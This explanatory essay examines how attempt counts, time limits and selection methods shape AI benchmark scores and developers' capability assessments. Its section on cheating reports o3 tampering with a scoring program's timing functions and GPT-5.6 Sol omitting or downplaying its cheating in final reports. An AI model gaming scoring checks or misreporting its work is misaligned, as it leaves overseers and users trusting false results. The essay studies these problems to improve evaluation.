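Eight workers use as much GPU time in three hours as one worker uses in 24. With that much GPU time, the scores were 54.7, 59.9 and 56.8. Each score had a standard error of almost four points, so no version was clearly ahead. Brilliantov and colleagues also found small differences among their search methods at 24 GPU-hours.

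With larger budgets, workers did better when they shared solutions. After 72 hours, the eight workers that shared solutions were 10.8 points ahead of the eight that worked independently, though both groups used the same amount of computation. The independent workers had almost stopped improving after about nine hours. By the end, they had used eight times as much GPU time as the single worker but scored about the same.

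In a run on a competition about magnetic interactions in molecules, workers built on a failed experiment and a weak solution that best-of-N, with its independent workers, would have thrown away. One worker added a second prediction task to a model, and the score fell. A later worker read the logs and noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze. Another worker then combined this with a data-processing method from a much weaker solution, and the agent eventually reached gold.

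The researchers fitted a formula to their results for N workers running for t hours:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The formula reproduces their scores if the logarithms are to base 10. For a total of 24 GPU-hours, it gives these percentiles:

| Workers | Hours each | Predicted percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 60.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 61.0 |
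| 8 | 3 | 59.6 |
| 24 | 1 | 53.0 |

The best way to divide 24 GPU-hours is among four workers for six hours each, but any number of workers from two to eight is within 1.4 points of that. The best number of workers grows with the square root of the budget, so it doubles when GPU time quadruples. It also depends on the model. With the constants the researchers fitted to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best division of the same budget is two workers for 12 hours each. They add that the formula describes their own agent, whose workers share solutions, so it does not apply to independent attempts.

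### Remembered solutions and faulty tasks

Winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are public, and the models may have seen them in training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a longer search could then raise scores by giving a model more chances to recall a solution. Extra attempts would have the same effect, so a comparison between short and long runs might partly measure which makes recall more likely.

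Brilliantov and colleagues looked for copied code by comparing their long-session agent's programs with 1,350 public solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs shared an unusual amount of code. The check would probably miss an idea that the agent remembered but implemented in new code. The researchers also tested agents on newer scientific tasks with no public collection of solutions, but they used those tasks to compare scaffolds, not short and long runs.

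Four of the 29 competitions also had known faults. Three gave the agent files containing the test answers or data that reveal them, and one lacked data that human competitors had. The researchers repaired all four before comparing their results with published scaffolds, but they used the original versions to compare Best-of-N with the long session. A single competition can move an average over 29 by up to 3.4 points, so a leak that helped only one method could account for much of the 5.09-point difference in percentile. Such a leak could not easily explain why the long session won more medals in 11 competitions and fewer in only two.

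## What do parallel attempts show on SWE-bench?

A patch on SWE-bench either passes the hidden tests or fails them, and the agent sees no score while it works. An agent with four patches for the same bug therefore has no score to rank them by, the way it can use validation scores on MLE-bench. The extra patches help only if its user can pick the right one without the hidden tests.

The agent does have some weaker evidence, because it can run the project's existing tests and write a script that reproduces the bug. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote such a script, changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted its patch after 12 steps. On other tasks the model took more than 100 turns or kept trying until it ran out of context. A reproduction script only tests the agent's own reading of the issue. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, the script and the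 patch will probably be wrong in the same way.

### Five tries and one score

For the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave each model five tries at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its main measure was still pass@1, because a real engineer has to write a change without knowing the tests it must pass. OpenAI also reported pass@128 for coding problems from its job interviews. Those problems come with their tests, so a candidate could run all 128 answers and submit one that passes.

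OpenAI calculated the pass@1 score from five tries at each task, leaving out tries that produced an empty patch and averaging the rest. It counted a task as failed if all five patches were empty. The four invented tasks in this table show how leaving out empty patches can raise a score.

| Task | Passed | Failed | Empty | Share of all tries | Share of non-empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
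| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 66.7% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | | 35% | 61.7% |

The higher figure is the success rate of a user who makes up to five attempts and submits the first patch that is not empty. Anyone can do this, since an empty patch is easy to spot, but in the example it takes an average of 2.6 attempts per task. The score is therefore closer to a best-of-five result under self-selection than to a single-attempt result.

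OpenAI used this rule with Agentless, an open-source scaffold, because o1 could not run code or edit files with tools. The scores were 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card (2025) reports averages over four tries using the company's own scaffold with tools. OpenAI said that errors did not significantly affect these results, unlike with Agentless. A version of o3 without safety training scored 71%. The rise from about 41% therefore reflects a better model, a different scaffold and probably a smaller effect from empty patches.

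Developers have also used different sets of tasks. OpenAI ran o3 on the 477 of 500 tasks that worked on its machines. A score of 71% on those tasks could be anything from 67.7% to 72.3% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would solve. That range is almost as wide as the gain some developers report from parallel attempts.

### From several patches to one

Anthropic's model announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, explains how the company chose a single answer from parallel attempts without using the hidden tests. Anthropic ran several attempts at each task and discarded every patch that broke one of the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. An internal scoring model then picked the best of the remaining patches.

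Suppose ten attempts produce four correct patches and six wrong ones, and three of the wrong ones break a visible test. A random pick from all ten is correct 40% of the time, and a random pick from the seven that pass the visible tests is correct 57% of the time. Any further improvement has to come from the scoring model. If all ten patches are wrong, no selection method can find a correct one.

The table gives Anthropic's scores with and without this kind of selection. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, an article that describes the company's results.

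| Model | Tasks | One attempt | Several attempts, one submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

Selecting among parallel attempts removed about a fifth of the failures in both cases. The single-attempt score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an average over ten trials. The prompt asked the model to write its own tests first and ideally to use its tools more than 100 times, so a single attempt could already include a lot of checking.

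Anthropic says only that it sampled "multiple" attempts, so readers cannot work out how much each extra attempt added. *Claude Sonnet 5*, by Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, allows a rough comparison. Verdent's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a pass@1 of 76.1% and a pass@3 of 81.2% on all 500 tasks. Anthropic's 82.0% is slightly higher, even though pass@3 assumes a perfect choice among the three patches. With the same scaffold, Anthropic would have needed more than three attempts to reach 82.0%, because selecting one patch cannot beat pass@k for the same attempts. Small differences between the two companies' scores mean little, because Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that pass@1 for the same model varied by as much as 1.2% between the companies that host it.

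Other developers have let models vote. Trae, a coding tool, used a selector agent that compared the candidate patches and added rounds of voting until one patch had the most votes. With Claude 3.7, it reached 70.6%, about the same as Anthropic achieved with its scoring model. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* puts the gain from combining attempts at 3–8%. The company thinks the method works because an agent's results vary widely between runs.

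Readers cannot always tell which method produced a published score. The product page *The best AI for developers* gave a headline figure of 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a customer who ran the model once per task could expect about 64%. The text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* quotes fine print about a second set of scores, for which an internal model picked the best of several samples. It calls the presentation arguably misleading because users had no access to the system behind those scores.

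Parallel attempts now have less room to raise scores. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to newer results that R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's system cards, so extra attempts could add at most 4.5 points.

### The limit set by an imperfect checker

An agent's user could also keep generating patches until one passes the available tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) limit how well this method can work.

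Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and f the chance that it is wrong but still passes. Assume that correct programs always pass. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

p / (p + f)

More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but do not change this ratio. If p and f are both 5%, half of the accepted programs are wrong, however many attempts are made.

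Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. Each has an extended version with many more tests, which the researchers used to check programs that had passed the original tests. For HumanEval, they generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model. Weaker models produced false positives more often. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

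False positives also become more common with more attempts, since the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, and on these 50% of attempts are correct and 2% are wrong but pass the tests. The other half are hard, and on these 1% of attempts are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. The user accepts the first patch that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Some patch passes | Correct patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | Correct minus wrong |
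|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 22.5 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 49.1% | 10.9% | 38.2 |
| 20 | 82.1% | 54.5% | 27.6% | 26.9 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 58.0% | 41.7% | 16.3 |

If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the last column gives the net benefit, which is highest at five attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was above zero, the best number of attempts was often less than ten, even though they set no penalty for computation. For weak models and high penalties, making no attempts was sometimes best.

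The "some patch passes" column shows the pass@k a benchmark would report if it used the same tests to accept and grade patches. This figure rises to nearly 100% while the share of correct patches stays below 60%. Stroebl and colleagues could see this difference only because they had a second, stricter set of tests. Pass@k on SWE-bench uses a single set, so it counts every false positive as a success.

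The ceiling depends on the checker, though, and a proof checker, for instance, accepts no wrong proofs. Most of the effect in the study came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling a good deal. Stroebl and colleagues also distinguish accepting the first program that passes from ranking all the candidates. Anthropic's procedure ranks the patches that pass the visible tests, so a good scoring model can avoid choosing a false positive. The procedure gained 4.8 points on hidden tests not used in the selection, so selection must have detected more than the visible tests could measure.

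These replies are stronger support for a modest number of attempts than for hundreds. Stroebl and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ranking stops improving as the number of samples grows. Their own experiments used tests written by people, but an agent fixing a new bug often has to write its own tests, and the researchers leave open how that would change the results. When Brown and colleagues used 250 attempts to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Lite, they relied on the hidden tests to select the right patch. A user without those tests would need another way to find it.

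### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

The hidden tests can also reject correct patches. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated on its SWE-bench page that 5–10% of the tasks in the Verified set contained errors. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) suggests a higher rate. OpenAI ran o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers then reviewed each of these tasks. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole set.

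In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch doesn't need. One task required a Python tool to read type hints, and its tests imported a function called get_annotation. The description didn't include that name, so any patch with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three errors.

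Overly strict tests can make pass@k rise for the wrong reason. If an agent always fixes the bug but picks the required function name in only 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%, and the entire rise comes from guessing the name. If the agent never guesses the name, its pass@k stays at zero and the task wrongly appears to be beyond its ability.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 sometimes failed, so the audit was more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax. A task whose tests accept incomplete fixes would probably have been among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, which the audit left out.

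The other problem is that models can recall some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added it.

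R&D World lists a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5. If the model ran on all 500 tasks, it failed only about 22, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those tests may be easier to satisfy than the reviewers thought, but recalled fixes probably explain part of the score.

Extra attempts give a model more chances to reproduce a fix from its training data, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues warned about Kaggle solutions. A scoring model trained on the original fix might also give higher scores to patches that resemble it, and would then select patches less accurately for a new bug.

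### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from a wider range of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their judgments put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

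In some of the broken tasks, strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions cause correct patches to fail. In others, tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. On tasks with low-coverage tests, pass@k can approach 100% even if the agent never produces a complete fix.

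A reader cannot correct a score by assuming that 70% is the maximum, because the top score is already higher. The best model must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy.

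The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Under pass@5, an agent can get full credit for a task by copying the fix in just one of its five attempts.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

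Even a sound test measures only part of what a software project's maintainers want from a patch. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

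The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. According to joelbkr, the title of METR's study has "many" instead of "most" because of this baseline.

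METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Only some of these are false positives as Stroebl and colleagues use the term. Those patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A user who cares only whether the software works would reject fewer.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. A test can be too strict even when the patch it rejects is wrong for other reasons, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. METR's sample was also small and came from three projects, while OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing.

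METR's study does not show how the approval rate would change with more attempts. A second attempt might produce an acceptable patch where the first only passed the tests. But the tasks an agent first solves on its tenth attempt are mostly hard, and false positives are likely to be more common on hard tasks. The gap between pass@k and the share of tasks with an acceptable patch could therefore widen as k grows.

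Maintainers would not be a perfect oracle either, because they rejected almost a third of the human patches. If those rejections were random, submitting a second, equally good patch would raise the approval rate from 68% to 90%. Each extra patch would also take maintainers' time, which pass@k does not count.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. When a patch's only fault is its style, revising it to address the reviewer's comments would probably help more than writing several new patches.

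## How do AI developers set these budgets when they assess self-improvement?

AI companies run some of these tests before they release a model, to decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's policy for these decisions, the Preparedness Framework, defines High and Critical capability levels for several kinds of risk. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if it is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". In December 2025, OpenAI concluded from four tests that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model built for programming, had not reached that level.

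### Why ruling out a capability takes a large budget

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task at least sometimes. A model that fails might have succeeded on the next attempt, with more hours or in a better scaffold, so a developer can rule out a capability only if the model still fails after being given every reasonable chance.

A model that fails every attempt might still be able to do the task. This table gives the highest success rate per attempt at which a model would have at least a 5% chance of failing every time.

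| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |

These limits apply to one task with one time limit. A hundred short attempts can't show what a longer one would have achieved.

OpenAI used a large budget when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software for days at a time, following many lines of investigation in parallel. It found some serious leads but never produced a complete working attack.

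The next model succeeded at this kind of task but needed more than a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no hints from the supervising experts. Its first attack worked after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Under MLE-bench's 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have recorded a failure, and more 24-hour attempts might have failed too.

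Showing that a model is dependable, by contrast, takes repeated success on a small budget.

### The self-improvement tests for GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI used four tests to rule out the High level for GPT-5.2-Codex:

- **OpenAI PRs:** the agent has to reproduce changes that employees made to the company's own code. Each sample is a single run.
- **MLE-bench-30:** the agent enters 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, with 24 hours for each and up to 100 hours in some experiments. The score is the medal rate, given as "pass@1 or pass@n".
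- **PaperBench-10:** the agent has to reproduce the results of ten AI research papers from scratch. The score is pass@1, with the model's reasoning effort at its Extra High setting.
- **OpenAI-Proof Q&A:** the agent has to explain the causes of 20 problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The score is pass@1.

The text of the card does not specify n for MLE-bench-30, the number of runs behind each score, or which experiments had 100 hours. These details matter because o1-preview's medal rate doubled when it had eight attempts instead of one.

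Not knowing the number of runs also makes it hard to compare models. GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench-30 but higher on PaperBench-10. In a single pass through 30 competitions, one medal changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of several points could be due to chance.

OpenAI also doesn't say in the text what score on these tests would have counted as High. For one of its biology tests, the same card gives a threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Without a similar figure for self-improvement, readers can't tell how far below High GPT-5.2-Codex was, or whether a few more attempts could have raised it to that level.

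The choice of tasks also affects the conclusion. OpenAI chose the 30 competitions from those "<50GB and <10h". If the ten hours refer to the time an engineer would need, as in the original MLE-bench, this excludes the hardest group. Excluding that group would raise scores, so a low score would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

OpenAI dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A in 2026 after a review found that the model could not have solved some of the problems under the test conditions. Impossible tasks lower the score on such a test, which can make a model seem to lack a capability it may have. No number of attempts would show which failures were due to impossible tasks.

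### One success or repeated success

In the same card, OpenAI used more attempts to assess cybersecurity, and it matched the measure to what an attacker would need.

Capture-the-flag challenges ask the agent to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. Counting a success in any of 12 attempts makes sense here because an attacker who has the string knows that the attack worked. But OpenAI says it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which is ambiguous. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the usual estimator gives a pass@12 of 75%, but picking the best 12 of the 16 would always include the success and give 100%.

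In the Cyber Range test, the agent must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. It passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of the 11 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, including one that the older model failed. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all 16 attempts 18.5% of the time, so the order of these two models could easily change if OpenAI repeated the test.

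For CVE-Bench, a test on known flaws in web applications, OpenAI calculated pass@1 by averaging three attempts at each of 34 tasks. It wanted to measure consistency, because an attacker who makes mistakes is more likely to be noticed and can't run many operations at once. Its security experts also consider the tasks fairly straightforward. A model has to do very well on all three tests before OpenAI considers it High in cybersecurity, so it must sometimes succeed at hard attacks and usually succeed at easier ones.

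Pass@1 is a rather poor measure of consistency, because a model that exploits half the flaws every time gets the same score as one that exploits every flaw half the time. OpenAI had three attempts per task, so it could have reported pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, without running any more.

Two models can look equal on one measure and very different on another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to OpenAI, Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The following estimates are based on those counts.

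| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 70% | 20% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 100% | 77.8% |
| At least one of ten succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Two attempts both succeed | 46.7% | 2.2% |

Both models would pass under the Cyber Range rule. They would look the same to an assessor who wants to know whether an attack is possible, but an assessor interested in whether someone could rely on the model would see a large improvement.

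The security company Irregular found a similar tie on 22 shorter challenges. Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved every challenge at least once, but their average success rates on challenges about avoiding detection were only 56% and 54%. Once models can solve every challenge at least once, only the average success rate can show further progress.

When a model is defending against attackers, the strict measure requires it to succeed on every attempt. OpenAI tested whether attackers could talk Astra into giving harmful help. With a budget of n attempts, Astra succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is the model's pass^n, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@n.

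### How the tests changed from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has replaced most of its self-improvement tests since 2025.

| Models and date | Tests | Main budgets stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Interview questions, SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI PRs, SWE-Lancer, PaperBench | pass@1 for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer and PaperBench |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI PRs, MLE-bench-30, PaperBench-10, OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 24 to 100 hours for MLE-bench-30; mostly pass@1 |
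| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Research debugging, KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised | Five hours and one GPU for PostTrainBench Lite; up to three scored submissions for MLE-Bench Revised |

OpenAI relied largely on single attempts when it assessed o3 and o4-mini. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming tasks, each model had one attempt per task, and OpenAI warned that results might vary significantly between runs. It also said that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds could raise them substantially.

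A lower bound can rule out a capability only if it is so far below the threshold that no plausible increase in budget would close the gap. It was reasonable to argue that the gap was that large in April 2025, when o3 scored 18% on PaperBench and o4-mini scored 24%. The models had near-perfect scores on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, so those questions no longer distinguished between them, but OpenAI pointed out that such questions take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year.

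The argument is weaker for Astra. OpenAI tested the model on 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but it still describes its test results as lower bounds that longer runs might raise.

Suppose Astra always solves the same 32 bugs. With five attempts at each bug, its score would rise to about 93% if it has a 20% chance of solving each of the other nine, but would stay at 78% if it has no chance of solving them. A single pass over the bugs cannot show which is the case, and the text of the card gives neither the number of attempts nor the threshold.

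OpenAI changed its tests with the launch of GPT-5.6 because some of the old ones were nearly saturated and the company wanted more realistic tasks. The new tests cover more of the work of building a model, but their budgets are not always larger. PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent five hours, compared with ten in the full version. It also has 12 tasks instead of 28, so one pass takes at most 60 GPU-hours instead of 280.

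The shorter limit could cause the test to miss some ability, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving beyond five hours on the full version. Extra attempts might not make up for the lost hours, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller counterpart Terra often relied on a narrow set of training strategies, and repeating those adds little.

In NanoGPT, the agent gets one H100 GPU and has to make a small language model train faster. The score is the share of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so a 100-minute training run would take less than 28 minutes. OpenAI says that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that success with such a small model does not show that an agent can run the largest training projects.

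MLE-Bench Revised changes both what the agent can see and how its score is computed. It has 72 problems, some from the original MLE-bench and some from 2025 and 2026. The agent can make up to three submissions and see their scores on the hidden test data, whereas in the original it had to rely on its own validation score. This feedback removes part of the selection gap, because the agent can correct for a misleading validation score or, if the rules allow, keep its best submission.

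The new score also depends on a second budget, the extra computation given to a reference system. OpenAI first uses this system to produce a range of strong solutions for each problem. It then runs the agent without the system and reports the percentile of the agent's solution within that range. If OpenAI gave the reference system more computation, its solutions would improve and the same agent solution would fall to a lower percentile.

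### Ruling out a model by comparison

Anthropic has compared its own models with one another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic judged that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In June, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test.

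This kind of argument works if the stronger model is below the threshold and would still be the stronger one with other budgets, even if the budget is too small to bring out everything the weaker model can do. The second condition is plausible when one model is behind on every test, but it could fail if that model is cheaper to run. Suppose a weaker model solves each task in 20% of its attempts, a stronger one in 40%, and the weaker one costs a fifth as much to run. For the price of one attempt by the stronger model, the weaker one gets five, which give it a 67% chance of solving the task at least once.

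Readers also need to know what budget a comparison used. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected a section that had described a limit of one million tokens when the budget was unlimited.

### Do small budgets understate the risk?

A test that allows one attempt and a few hours can miss much of what an AI company could get from its own model. The company has far more computing power than the test allows, can run thousands of attempts, and can improve the scaffold until something works. In a self-improvement assessment, the company running the test is also the most likely user of the capability, so its real budget is a better guide to the risk than an ordinary customer's.

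The usual objection to pass@k is that it overstates what a user could obtain, because the user still has to find the successful attempt. How much this matters depends on the task. In NanoGPT and KernelGen 1P (which asks the agent to write faster code for OpenAI's own chips), OpenAI can check each program and measure its speed. It could run 100 attempts and keep the fastest correct program, so the best of 100 is close to what it would obtain in practice. Reporting a single attempt understates the model's value for this work.

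A research bug is harder to solve through repeated attempts. If 20 attempts produce 20 different explanations, the researchers have to test them, and each test might take another training run. Checking whether an agent has reproduced a paper is also a lot of work. PaperBench has 8,316 separately graded items across 20 papers. Pass@k would be too generous a measure for these tasks unless the company had an easy way to pick out the right answer.

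The High threshold adds a complication because it compares the model to an engineer. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is not equivalent to a competent employee, but it might still speed up research a great deal if the company can recognise the success with little effort. A developer could then be right that its model is below the threshold and still underestimate the effect on its own research.

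Reporting both kinds of score would make these judgments easier to check. OpenAI did this for SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, where it measured pass@1, pass@4 and total tokens. Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. For the self-improvement tests, reporting pass@1 and a larger k at the same time limit would show whether the model fails consistently or only needed another try.

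### Cheating and generous budgets

Extra attempts, like extra hours, give a model more chances to cheat. OpenAI reports that in METR's tests of o3, the model tampered with the scoring program in five of 24 attempts at one RE-Bench task. For example, it replaced the functions that measured its program's running time. At that rate, a set of eight attempts would have an 85% chance of including at least one with tampering, and the false score would probably be the highest of the eight. METR therefore scores a successful cheat as zero, but this works only if the testers notice the cheating.

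A user may not be able to tell from an agent's own report that it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI, the model often played down its cheating in its final message or left it out, even when it had called the strategy cheating in its private reasoning. Someone who picked the most impressive of many attempts could easily end up with a false result.

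Removing the cheating attempts is also a problem when it leaves too little data for a precise estimate. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Discarding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

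METR did not consider this a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but based this judgment on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

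## How can agents and human researchers be given comparable budgets?

OpenAI's High level compares a model with an engineer, and MLE-bench compares an agent with the people who entered each Kaggle competition. Whether the agent scores higher than the humans depends on how long each side worked, what equipment it had and how many attempts it made. These budgets usually differ, and the human budget is often unknown.

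### Kaggle entrants and MLE-bench agents

MLE-bench (Chan et al.) takes its human scores from the leaderboards of finished Kaggle competitions. Entrants often had weeks or months, while an agent has 24 hours. But a leaderboard doesn't show how long anyone worked, so a team in 200th place may have spent two months or a single evening. Entrants' hardware is also uncertain, because Kaggle offers a free GPU with 16 GB of memory, less than the 24 GB of MLE-bench's A10, but many entrants use their own machines.

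Entrants also had more feedback than agents on MLE-bench, which never see a test score. A common limit on Kaggle is five scored submissions a day, which adds up to about 300 over two months.

The agents' main advantage is newer technology, since many of the competitions are years old. Chan and colleagues allowed for this when they rated how complex each competition would be for an engineer today, but the medal thresholds still come from the original entries. A medal therefore means the agent's result would have ranked highly at the time. An engineer with one day and today's methods might also win a medal.

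An agent can also look impressive because it can make many attempts quickly. Kaggle's Grandmaster rank requires five gold medals, and o1-preview won seven on average in one pass over the 75 competitions. A person who spent a month on each would need more than six years to enter them all. Chan and colleagues add that some of these competitions never awarded medals on Kaggle, and that their datasets and grading differ slightly from the originals.

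### Eight researchers on PaperBench

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) recorded the hours spent by both agents and humans in *PaperBench*. They recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and asked them to replicate four of the benchmark's 20 papers from scratch. The score is the weighted share of a paper's detailed requirements that the replication meets.

| | People | o1 |
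|---|---|---|
| Attempts per paper | 3 | 3 |
| Score reported | Best of three | Average of three |
| Time | Up to 48 hours, part-time over four weeks | 36 hours |
| GPU | One A10, or one A100 in four attempts | One A10 |

The study compares an agent with people who worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. The hours include experiments that ran unattended overnight, so 48 hours may contain much less than 48 hours of human work.

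At first, o1 scored higher than the people, but it made little progress after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. At 48 hours, they scored 41.4% on three of the papers, compared with o1's 26.6%. Work on the fourth paper had stopped at 24 hours. Starace and colleagues say that agents had also led early and fallen behind people later in METR's RE-Bench.

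Part of the gap arises because the human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average. Starace and colleagues report three 12-hour runs by o1 on each of the 20 papers. The average score is 24.4%, but the best runs on each paper average 29.8%. A similar gain on the three papers in the human study would put o1 at about 32% and reduce the gap from 15 points to nine. On the other hand, one of the people who stopped after a week might have overtaken the person who continued.

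With 36 hours instead of 12, o1's average score on all 20 papers rose only slightly, from 24.4% to 26.0%. Its score for writing the right code did not improve, but its score for reproducing the papers' results rose from zero to 1.4%.

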